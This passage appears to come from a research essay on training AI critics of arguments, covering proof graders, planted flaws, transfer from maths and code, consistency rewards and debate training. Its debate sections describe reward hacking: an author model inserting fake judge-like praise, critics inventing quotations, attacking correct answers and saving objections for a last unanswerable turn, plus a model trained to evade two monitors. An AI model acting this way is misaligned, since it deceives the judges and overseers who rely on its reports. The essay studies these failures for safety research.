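Mathematicians scored some of the critic's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the second grader learned through RL to predict those scores. Shao and colleagues then trained the critic with the combined reward. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out for validation, and the critic's own predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

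The second grader produced both quality figures, so part of the increase could come from the critic learning what this grader accepts. The grader also usually gives high ratings to analyses that name no error, so the starting figure of 0.85 overstates the critic's initial quality. But the critic did not get worse at predicting scores, as it probably would have if it had simply stopped naming errors.

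The team used the same idea on the model that writes the proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it, the model tended to claim success even if the critic could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore based 0.76 of the reward on the proof's score and 0.24 on the self-assessment. If the proof is worthless, the model still gets 0.24 for describing its errors accurately, but nothing for calling it perfect. A model that writes arguments could likewise get some reward for conceding a good objection, provided that a judge can tell when the concession is right.

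*AdvancedMathBench* has a cleaner comparison, because the second of its graders works from errors that experts marked. This grader matched experts' assessments 96.7% of the time. The researchers rewarded one critic only for its verdict and another for both its verdict and its reasons, then tested both on 94 new proofs. The critic rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% of the flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. The difference in rejections amounts to fewer than five proofs, but rewarding the reasons at least did not make the verdicts worse.

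In the same work, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of flawed proofs for the right reasons. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, and the researchers attributed 94 of these mistakes to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real error.

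Training on too many flawed proofs can cause this strictness. When the researchers added more proofs with expert-marked errors, their critic's acceptance rate for valid proofs fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. They then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections and checked the results with other strong models. After they added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training set, the acceptance rate rose to 81.4%. A critic trained on arguments that all contain planted flaws could become too strict in the same way, but repairing an argument doesn't produce one that everybody agrees is sound.

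### Errors beyond code and proofs

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects flawed reasoning in several other fields. For each of 191 graduate-level science questions, a model drafted a misleading solution and an expert tried to make its error subtle enough to fool people without training in the field. Experts changed most of the drafts, and some altered the answer choices because they could not otherwise write a convincing wrong argument. The medical set uses natural errors instead. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question on 319 questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. For 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered agreed with the answer key, and the team marked them as unreliable.

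The legal part of the collection comes closest to ordinary argument. Models argued for opposite answers to questions about contract and evidence law, and three attorneys checked every sentence. All three considered 223 of the 522 sentences correct, and at least two found a problem in 196. Only one attorney objected to each of the remaining 103, about a fifth of the total. The team labelled these ambiguous and left them out of its tests.

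The team also tested a single legal expert on the unambiguous sentences. The expert recognised 82% of the flawed ones but gave the same explanation as the annotators for only 59%, so the explanations differed in at least a quarter of the cases where the expert correctly rejected a sentence. A language model decided whether two explanations matched, and its errors could explain some of this gap. If the rest is real, rewarding a critic for matching one attorney's explanation would often penalise competent objections.

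Errors were hardest to find in arguments that reached the right conclusion. GPT-4 wrote explanations of why certain programs did or did not work, and programmers found problems in about half of those with the right verdict. When Recchia and colleagues tested human experts on flawed explanations, the experts identified the known error only 26% of the time if the verdict was right, compared with 60% if it was wrong. Readers who know that a conclusion is wrong can infer that the argument contains an error, but a critic of a philosophical argument never has that clue.

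### Breaking the claims of a research paper

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in whole research papers, using 623 papers accepted at a large machine learning conference in 2025. A model listed each paper's main claims and then, for each claim, edited one or more passages so that the paper no longer supported it. This method needs no fixed list of error types, and a single error can affect several parts of a paper.

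Most of the errors were too easy. The researchers discarded every error that a fresh copy of the same model judged too easy or could find once it knew that the paper contained one. Of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote, 468 passed every step. The researchers then kept one error per paper for each of two editing models, which gave them a collection of 713 papers with errors. In a sample of 118, human checkers judged 110 of the errors valid. The others only restated an assumption or pointed to a limitation that the paper already had.

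Of five leading models from 2025 that were tested, GPT-5 did best, finding the error 19.2% of the time when it could point to three passages and 39.1% when it could point to ten. Newer models may do much better. The scoring is a poor reward as it stands, because it depends only on whether the critic pointed to an affected passage. A critic that picked the right paragraph for an absurd reason would get full credit, as Shao and colleagues' first critic could.

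The team chose accepted papers partly to reduce the risk that a model would report a genuine flaw and lose credit for missing the planted one. Peer review only partly reduces this risk, because committees sometimes accept papers with incorrect proofs. Using natural errors avoids the problem, but they take a lot of work to collect. Xi, Rao and colleagues report that Son and colleagues annotated 91 errors in 83 real papers by hand.

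### Planting a flaw in an argument

The editor of an argument doesn't need to start from a sound text. It's enough that the edit breaks a link between a reason and a conclusion, so that people who disagree about the conclusion can still agree that the new version is worse. Suppose the author of the monitoring proposal has added the second monitor and writes:

> The second monitor's flags never affect the reward, so if its flag rate falls as well, deceptive plans have probably become rarer.

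The editor changes the first half to "The second monitor's flags also lower the reward" and leaves the rest unchanged. The sentence still reads as smoothly, but the second monitor no longer provides independent evidence, because the model can now learn to evade both monitors. Supporters and opponents of monitoring could both accept this reasoning.

A trainer can check whether an objection targets the planted flaw by showing a judge both the original and the edited text. An objection that works only against the edited text has probably found the flaw. Objection B, that a smaller model can't understand a larger one, applies equally to both versions and gets no reward. The valid objection that the two monitors may share blind spots also applies to both and gets no reward, so failing this test doesn't show that an objection is bad.

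Planted flaws also mustn't be recognisable from their style. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether somebody had altered a program. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better, so a large critic might learn to recognise tampering instead of bad reasoning. When planting flaws in arguments, the trainer could have the same editor make harmless changes to other passages, such as rewording a reason without weakening it. A critic that only looked for edited sentences would then object to these too and lose reward.

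The hardest part is probably making planted flaws resemble natural ones. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and it did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. This effect could be stronger with arguments, because an editor will mostly plant flaws that others can confirm, such as contradictions and missing conditions. Planting a word that shifts its meaning over three pages, or a worry that the author never considered, is much harder to do so that two readers recognise the same flaw. A critic trained on easily confirmed flaws could become very good at checking logic but miss the objections that matter most to a safety proposal.

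### A second grader for arguments

Shao and colleagues claim that checking a stated error is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. They don't report a direct measurement, but they say that in their last two rounds of training, automatic labels based on this check replaced human labels and agreed well with experts. The claim is plausible for proofs because a stated error usually concerns one step, and the grader can check whether that step follows.

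How much this helps with arguments depends on the objection. The bad objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument is that the first premise contains an "ought", and a grader can reject it by rereading one sentence and noticing that it reports a belief. Objection B doesn't rest on a misreading like this. To reject it, the grader has to know that recognising a stated plan is often easier than devising one, which can't be confirmed from the proposal. Even the Aunt Dahlia objection is not always caught, since Claude Opus 4 praised it.

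The grader's instructions can also make its task harder than necessary. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses a second model to check a first model's step-by-step reviews of maths solutions. The second model is told to look for errors that the first one missed, so it has to review the solution again. Shao and colleagues' grader checks only the errors that the critic named. Before using either method on arguments, a trainer could have several experts list a text's serious flaws and then separately rate a fixed set of objections to it. If the experts agree no better on the ratings than on the lists, checking named errors in arguments is no easier than looking for missed ones.

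Without an expert score, R_score drops out of the formula and only R_meta remains. Because R_meta doesn't count missed errors, a critic that always reports no flaw would earn 1 every time under Shao and colleagues' rules. The trainer would have to give a lower fixed reward for reporting no flaw, such as the r0 = 0.5 used earlier.

Planted flaws let the trainer score some answers without a full answer key, because "no serious flaw" is wrong for every text with a planted flaw. Suppose half of the texts contain one. On these, the critic scores 1 for describing the planted flaw and 0 for any other answer. On the rest, it scores 0.5 for answering "no serious flaw". A critic that always gives that answer averages 0.25. A critic that finds 60% of the planted flaws and otherwise answers "no serious flaw" averages 0.55. This advantage of 0.30 is much larger than the 0.03 advantage for diligence in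 the earlier example.

The planted texts would not make bluffing more attractive either. Neither a spurious objection nor silence is rewarded on them, so for a critic that can't tell which texts the editor has changed, the choice between the two depends only on the untouched texts. Silence is the better choice there only if r0 is greater than q, the rate at which the judge accepts spurious objections. The trainer can't learn q for natural arguments from planted flaws. The second grader can lower q by catching misquotations and invented steps, but experts would still have to check a sample of the objections it accepts.

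## Whether training in maths and code carries over to arguments

If skill carries over between fields, a critic trained only on texts whose flaws can be confirmed, such as programs and proofs, might also write good objections to arguments. A trainer could then skip most of the work of planting flaws and rating objections. The critic also could not learn the weaknesses of a judge of arguments, because it would never train against one.

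### Three abilities that might carry over

Criticising an argument well takes at least three abilities, and maths and code might teach some of them without the others.

Spotting errors is the skill most likely to carry over. A critic that has read thousands of proofs has practised checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Objection A to the monitoring proposal is about this kind of error, since a low flag rate doesn't imply that the deceptive plans are gone. Proofs rarely contain other flaws, such as a word that changes meaning or a moral intuition the author overlooked.

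Whether a critic admits that it found no flaw depends on how well it knows its own reliability. Suppose training on proofs has taught it to object whenever it is more than 40% confident. If it is 60% confident in its objections to arguments, but only 20% of those objections are sound, it will object when it should stay silent. The critic gets no reward on arguments, so this overconfidence isn't corrected as it would be on proofs.

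Judging how much a flaw matters is probably the hardest skill to learn from proofs. One false step can reduce a proof's score to zero, whereas an argument with several independent reasons may lose only a third of its support when one of them fails. Arguments also leave many premises unstated. In a collection of 3,175 arguments described below, about 41% of the premises needed to reach the conclusion were missing. A critic that had learned to treat every gap as an error would report errors in nearly all of these arguments.

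### Longer reasoning and the rating of objections

Many recent models can "think", which means they write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers train this ability with RL, and it has brought rapid progress in maths and code. Cooper and colleagues (2025) compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking on the LMCA expert ratings. Some pairs were a single model with thinking switched on and off, and others were two related models. The table shows the weighted pairwise ranking error, where lower is better.

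| Model or pair of models | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.135 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-30B, Thinking and Instruct | 0.138 | 0.139 |
| Magistral Medium and Mistral Medium | 0.141 | 0.145 |
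| Qwen3-4B, Thinking and Instruct | 0.149 | 0.142 |
| Magistral Small and Mistral Small | 0.150 | 0.165 |

Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. On average it lowered the error by 0.0013, or about 1%. The largest difference in the table, 0.015, is smaller than the margin of error of any single score. The models also had room to improve. On the 52 objections that the experts discussed at length, GPT-5's error against the group's final average was 0.068, while the experts' first ratings had errors of 0.007 to 0.024. These figures are rough because the sample is small.

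Cooper and colleagues found this surprising because they believe longer reasoning can improve the ratings. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on maths and code, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. They did not test this explanation.

The results of this comparison could have other explanations. The prompt already led models to reason in writing about each of the seven ratings, so even the models "without thinking" did some reasoning. And where thinking can be turned on or off in a single model, both rows come from the same weights. If training in maths had made Opus 4 a better judge of arguments in general, both of its scores would have improved, and the difference between them would not reflect that improvement.

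Other scores in the same paper suggest some transfer. OpenAI's o3, a thinking model, had an error of 0.094, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't think and has a version date within two days of o3's, had 0.127. The smaller models from the same week, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, had errors of 0.104 and 0.128. These gaps are larger than any in the table, but the models may differ in size and in other parts of their training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did well without thinking. Its error was 0.103, compared with 0.122 for o1, an early thinking model whose version is two months newer.

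In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), written reasoning clearly helped at least one strong judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The test compared the judge with and without written reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 result and can't show where the model learned to reason about arguments.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Newer models are much better at the tasks that Cooper and colleagues use to measure conceptual reasoning. Their Conceptual Reasoning Index, announced in August 2026, combines three benchmarks.

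| Benchmark | Weight | What the model does | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates objections, which the index compares with experts' ratings | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | States probabilities and preferences that should be logically consistent | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | About 100 |

Random guessing scores zero on the index, and the ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues report that scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening.

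DTBench is the part most like a maths exam. Its questions are about situations where an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do, such as when a model has to cooperate with a copy of itself. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing gets 40% of them right. Another 130 ask which decision theory a model favours and aren't scored, because they have no correct answer. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the scored questions right, while the best models remain well below the ceiling on LMCA and ACCoRD. This gap could arise because models learn fastest where answers can be checked, but DTBench may simply be easier.

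The rising trend is consistent with transfer but doesn't establish it, because developers changed much else while they were training models heavily on maths and code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use, long office tasks, mathematics and science. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that this earlier model was trained on both human and AI feedback. Raters who preferred well-argued answers could have taught a model to reason about philosophy without any help from maths. Larger models, better texts and deliberate practice on arguments could have the same effect, and comparing released models can't separate these causes.

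Scores on the index also don't simply follow general ability. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as at least as capable overall as Opus 5, yet Opus 5 scored higher, even though Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused a question. Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash likewise lead their companies' models on many other benchmarks but not on this one. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the pseudonymous essayist williawa (2026) goes further and calls weakness in conceptual reasoning almost independent of overall capability. That claim is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement of each laboratory's most capable models on the index, but the exceptions do suggest that strength in other areas doesn't reliably predict strength in conceptual reasoning.

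The index is also limited for training critics because it doesn't yet cover how well models write objections or whether they can refrain from writing one.

The limited evidence on writing counterexamples is less encouraging. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model produce counterexamples to a definition and another copy repair the definition, over thousands of rounds and 20 concepts. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. Counterexamples are also valued in mathematics, but they are easier to check there. The number 2 is prime and even, so it refutes the claim that all primes are odd, but whether the Pope refutes the definition of a bachelor as an unmarried man depends on how people use the word "bachelor".

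### Learning to write out an argument's premises

A controlled experiment can separate causes that are mixed together in released models. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct arguments by listing every stated and unstated premise so that together they imply the conclusion. The training used arguments rather than maths or code, but it borrowed a mechanical check from logic.

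A reconstruction of the monitoring proposal would have to include the unstated premise that a model whose plans draw almost no flags has stopped making the kind of plans the monitor is meant to flag. Objection A denies this premise, and is much easier to find once someone has written the premise down.

To produce the training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstructed an argument and translated the reconstruction into formal logic. A program called a SAT solver then checked whether the premises implied the conclusion. If so, the model translated the logic back into English and checked that the reconstruction was accurate, complete and free of anything unnecessary. If either check failed, the model tried again. Most of the 3,175 arguments came from debating handbooks, newspapers, websites and other language models.

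Passing the solver's logical check doesn't show that the original argument was good, because adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" makes any argument valid. Only the judge model assesses whether the reconstruction is faithful to the text, and its judgments matched people's in 89.5% of comparisons.

Ryu and colleagues trained base Qwen3 models on the reconstructions and then on each of seven tasks, and compared them with models trained on the tasks alone. They also trained two models already trained as assistants on the reconstructions, and tested them on the tasks without any practice. The table gives the change in score in percentage points. Its second column gives the results when the first stage used AAAC, a set of artificial arguments that a program generated from rules of formal logic.

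| Task | 8B model, reconstructions first | 8B model, formal logic first | 4B assistant, reconstructions only | 7B assistant, reconstructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality (WebisArgQuality20) | +2.8 | +2.7 | +1.8 | +11.5 |
| Argument quality (UKPConvArg2) | +0.4 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Argument quality (WebisCMV20) | +3.4 | −1.8 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| Novelty of an argument | +0.3 | −3.2 | +4.3 | −2.2 |
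| Finding an unstated premise | +1.0 | −1.0 | +2.1 | +4.3 |
| Legal reasoning | +8.2 | +6.9 | −3.7 | +1.5 |
| Logical reasoning | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +3.7 |
| Average | +2.4 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +3.0 |

The 8B model improved on all seven tasks after learning from reconstructions, and so did a 4B model, by an average of 3.6 points. Most of the gains were small, and legal reasoning accounts for almost half of the 8B model's total gain. The assistants are more like a critic that is never rewarded for the final task. They improved in 11 of 14 comparisons and got worse in the other three.

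The formal-logic column is the most relevant to transfer from checkable fields. Training on logic exercises with exactly known answers improved legal reasoning about as much as training on the reconstructions did, but the model got worse on four of the seven tasks, including two of the three on argument quality. Training on real arguments transferred much more reliably than training on formal logic. This experiment used worked examples instead of RL, though, and its logic exercises were far simpler than a modern proof.

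Learning to reconstruct arguments might still be poor training for a critic. When Ryu and colleagues included fallacious arguments in the training set, performance on the other tasks fell, so they left those arguments out. They attribute the fall to the small number of fallacies in the test tasks. A critic will meet many fallacies, and none of the seven tasks required the model to write an objection.

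### Consistency as a reward

ACCoRD is a different kind of check that needs no answer key. It puts related questions to separate copies of a model and tests whether the answers can all be true together. If one copy estimates the probability of A and another the probability that A and B are both true, the second number must not be higher than the first. Models wrote nearly 14,000 such constraints for the full dataset, and the index uses the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved.

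A trainer could reward a critic for satisfying constraints like these on any topic. In the monitoring example, let A be "the trained model still plans deception" and B be "its flag rate is below one in 100,000". Suppose that, if a laboratory trained many models this way, 60% would still plan deception, and 50% would do so with a low flag rate. Two models give these estimates:

| | P(A) | P(A and B) | Consistent? | Sum of the two errors |
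|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 0.60 | 0.50 | – | – |
| First model | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes | 1.07 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.55 | No | 0.15 |

The consistency reward would go to the first model, which rates the danger as almost negligible. The second model's answers contain a logical mistake but are far closer to the truth.

An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong. The second model's P(A and B) exceeds its P(A) by 0.05, so its errors must add up to at least 0.05 whatever the truth is. But the check can't show which answer to change. Raising P(A) to 0.55 would bring the model closer to the truth and lowering P(A and B) to 0.02 would take it much further away, yet either change would earn the full reward.

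Under strong training pressure, a model could also satisfy the constraints without reasoning about the questions. If it made up one complete story about the world and assigned a probability of 1 to every claim in the story and 0 to every other claim, it would obey every law of probability, even if the whole story were false.

Consistency checks can also cover a critic's own objections. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model writes something to meet a criterion, and a second call to the same model judges whether the text meets it. A trainer could ask a critic for an objection that refutes a central claim, then ask a fresh copy whether the objection does so. This would catch objections the critic can recognise as bad, but miss errors it makes in both roles. If Claude Opus 4 had written the bad objection about Aunt Dahlia, for example, the objection would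 probably have passed.

Cooper and colleagues use inconsistency mainly as a warning not to trust a model's reasoning on a topic by default. This is safer than rewarding consistency, which would give the model an incentive to make its answers agree just to raise its score.

### A direct test

To test transfer directly, researchers could start with copies of one model and give them different training:

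- One group learns to criticise proofs and programs, with rewards for correct verdicts and for naming real errors, as in the training of proof graders.
- Another spends the same amount of computing power on solving maths and coding problems, without criticising anything.
- A third gets no further training.
- A fourth trains on expert-rated objections to arguments, to show how much improvement is possible.

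The second group is there because practice in maths might improve a critic even if practice in criticism adds nothing. Each kind of training would need several runs, since two runs of the same method can differ by chance.

All four groups would then criticise arguments from philosophy and AI alignment that none of them had seen. To measure error-spotting, the researchers could plant one flaw in each of 400 arguments and count how many each critic finds. A rise from 50% to 60% in the share found would be almost three times the standard error. To measure restraint, they could give the critics another 100 arguments with only harmless edits, allow the answer "no serious flaw", and have experts rate any objections. If each critic raised at most one objection per text, rating one run from each group would take at most about 67 hours of expert time. To measure how well the critics judge a flaw's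 weight, the researchers would have them all estimate the centrality and strength of the same LMCA objections, multiply the two estimates, and compare the results with the products of the experts' ratings.

Measuring the abilities separately would show whether a critic from the first group finds more planted flaws only because it objects to everything, since such a critic would also object to the harmlessly edited arguments. If error-spotting carried over but restraint and a sense of proportion did not, a trainer could use maths and code to teach error-spotting and keep the scarce expert ratings for the other two.

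## Debate training: critics rewarded for convincing a judge

If maths can't be relied on to teach a critic about arguments, the trainer needs a judge of arguments, and models trained against a judge tend to exploit its weaknesses. Debate training adds an opponent that can point out when this happens. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute.

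An author answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and a judge weaker than both decides whether the answer is correct. The author's reward is r, the share of the judge's votes that go to the author, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The author and the critic are usually two copies of one model, and training updates both while the judge stays fixed.

### Why conceding earns almost nothing

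Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones when the critic concedes. A spurious objection lowers the acceptance of right answers to 70%, and a sound objection lowers the acceptance of wrong answers to 20%. The critic's average reward is then:

| Author's answer | Critic concedes | Critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | 0.80 |

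A critic that admits an answer is right earns a sixth of what it could earn by bluffing. In the earlier model of bluffing, the trainer could prevent this by setting the reward for silence, r0, high enough. In debate, the trainer can't choose r0 because the rules fix it at the judge's chance of rejecting an unchallenged answer.

Debate might still be good for the author in this example, because the critic's objections give the author a stronger incentive to be right, even though every objection to a right answer is spurious. If nobody objects, a right answer earns the author 0.15 more than a wrong one (0.95 against 0.80). If the critic always objects, it earns 0.50 more (0.70 against 0.20).

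### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a large test of debate training on competition maths. They chose maths because the answer key let them measure how often the judge was wrong, though the debaters' rewards never depended on the key.

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the author and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The author solved slightly fewer than the judge at first, but soon solved more. Both players could reason privately before writing the text that the judge saw.

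The judge voted eight times on each answer, so an author with six votes earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The word limit for objections was 50, 100 or 150, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. For comparison, the team trained one author on the judge's votes without a critic and another directly on the true answers.

| Source of the author's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
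|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 0.7263 |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 0.7474 |
| True answers | 0.7730 |

Debate scored 0.7474, recovering 45% of the gap between the judge's votes (0.7263) and the true answers (0.7730). The gain is only about two percentage points, and the 45% is a rough figure because the team trained on the true answers only once.

The behaviour after the peak matters more, because a trainer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks. The author's accuracy fell as training continued without a critic, but stayed close to its highest value with one. A method that stays near its peak accuracy is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

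The team measured reward hacking by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Without a critic, this correlation declined steadily. The author learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an opponent and praised the solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

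In one of these problems, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The author answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always arrives straight after lunch. Letter 9 could already have been typed or could arrive later in the afternoon, so the correct count is 704. The author added remarks around its answer in which an imaginary critic found no flaws, and the real judge accepted the answer.

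The tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while each problem needs somewhat different maths. If the same is true of arguments, a model could learn tricks that work on all arguments from a few texts on which the judge is easy to fool.

### What the critics learned to write

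With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the author stopped imitating the judge. Less encouragingly, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The trained critics behaved the same way whether they were instructed to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution.

Some objections were good. In one problem, the author calculated a minimum value, and the critic changed the verdict to the correct one by pointing out that no positive numbers could produce it. Critics also learned to complain about steps the author had skipped and to quibble about a problem's wording, such as whether its numbers had to be real. The quibbles won some of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

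A spurious objection from late in training shows how such a bluff works. The problem was to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The author found x = 64 and x = 1/4 using the rule that the square of the middle term equals the product of the outer two. It checked separately that x = 1, which makes the first term zero, doesn't work. The critic said the author was wrong and had contradicted itself by calling the rule valid only for a nonzero first term and then applying it to every case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected this objection, since the separate check covers the exception.

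The critic missed a more interesting objection. At x = 1/4 the three terms are −2, 0 and 0, and some definitions of a geometric sequence don't allow zeros. This objection is about a definition, so it is closer to the ones philosophers raise, and the answer key simply follows one definition.

The judge could catch this bluff because it could do the algebra. When the team prevented the judge from reasoning privately and limited its written verdict to 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the author's solution or falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and these bluffs easily persuaded the judge. A judge of philosophical arguments is probably closer to this weakened judge, because it can't settle a dispute by calculating.

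Letting the author reply to the objection helped the weakened judge. With a reply, the author's accuracy under the weakened judge almost matched its accuracy under the normal judge without one. The replies were often no more civil than the objections, with capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge focused more on the maths. Adding a reply made no difference with the normal judge.

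All of these results depend on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. The author's accuracy collapsed, since a right answer earns the author nothing extra when the judge rejects right and wrong answers equally often. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that a short limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. This would be a bigger problem for arguments, where the critic may have to reconstruct the author's reasoning before explaining what is wrong with it.

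The team also tried allowing draws, which might have given critics a reason to concede. In preliminary runs, neither this nor using a critic that didn't learn worked better than having no critic.

### Critics trained on the true answers

To find out whether the critics could do better, the team trained some of them on the answer key while keeping the author fixed. It used two rewards. The critic earned the first for correctly classifying the author's answer as right or wrong, and the second when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading the critique.

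The critics learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. They also learned to bring the judge to the correct verdict, but slowly. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

The second reward removes the incentive to bluff. A critic that confirms a right answer earns the full reward if the judge agrees, and a critic that talks the judge out of a right answer earns nothing. This reward requires an answer key, so for arguments, a trainer could use it only on texts with a known verdict, such as those with a planted flaw.

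### Better answers and worse verdicts

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare their results with those of a smaller experiment from July 2026, in which the author's accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge. The author and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B working on the harder problems in MATH. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or Qwen3-30B itself. In the short version of the game, the critic spoke once, after the author. In the long version, the author then replied to the critic's objection, and the critic had a final turn.

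With the Llama judge, both versions made the author more accurate than training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, though less accurate than training on the true answers. With the Qwen judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge was nearly always right at the start. The curves came from a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

The judge's share of correct verdicts, by contrast, fell. In the long version with the Llama judge, it dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more right answers. With the Qwen judge, the decline was slower and less extreme.

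The critics had found two strategies. One was to condemn every solution, good or bad, as incomplete and inadequate, using harsh, emotional language. The other appeared only in the long version. The critic first wrote that the solution seemed correct, leaving the author nothing to answer, and then called it incorrect in the final turn, when the author could no longer reply.

The author could keep improving while the judge rejected so many right answers because the judge rejected wrong answers even more often. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns the author four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours right answers. But the critic earns an average reward of 0.80 for attacking a right answer, so training also reinforces those attacks.

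The team suggested two fixes. The first is to penalise the critic heavily when the author can show that an objection is spurious. But somebody has to decide whether the author has shown it, and an author that benefits from the penalty will call every objection spurious. The second is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time, which stops the critic from tailoring its final attack to the author's final defence. The critic could still save a new objection for its final statement, so the rules would also have to make the judge ignore objections first raised there.

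Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the difference from their own results to the other team's choice of model and problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the answers, so it had little left to learn. They think this is why the other team limited each turn to 768 tokens, which artificially weakened the model. DeepMind used stronger models and harder problems, and updated all the model's weights.

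This may be part of the explanation, but the length of the objections probably matters at least as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows more than 500 words, several times DeepMind's maximum. DeepMind's critics also dominated the game when they could write at length, and at 150 words they already used bold type and more aggressive language. The two experiments therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. Critics in both learned to attack right answers, but DeepMind's word limits kept the attacks from ruining the judge's verdicts.

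### Whether it matters if the critic lies

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a lying critic is acceptable. They would deploy only the author's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic's only job is to make the author's reward more accurate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the best possible case whether or not the client is guilty. To withstand such a critic, the author needs a very convincing answer.

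One of their experiments supports this view. They told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The author's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

There are two reasons for more concern. First, the same model plays both roles, so the one that writes the deployed answers has also had practice at deceiving a judge. The team leaves the broader effect of debate training on deception to future work. Second, a model writing maths solutions can satisfy a relentless critic only by being right or by fooling the judge, but a model writing arguments can also hedge every claim until there is little left to attack.

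The same behaviour is a failure for anyone who wants to use the critic itself. It will object as confidently to a sound safety proposal as to a bad one, so a researcher can't tell from receiving an objection whether the proposal is flawed. The critic does find real flaws when they exist, so it could still help a reader who has time to check everything it writes, but the reason for building a critic was to save people that work.

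### When a critic helps a weak judge

Debate training can work only if objections help the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) studied this without training any models. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In one condition, the judge saw only the answer and the strong model's defence of it. In the other, a second copy of the strong model also read the answer, chose whether to agree with it, and gave reasons.

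They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally. The table shows how many points the critic added and how often the judge did its own checks in debates it judged correctly.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge did its own checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 91% |
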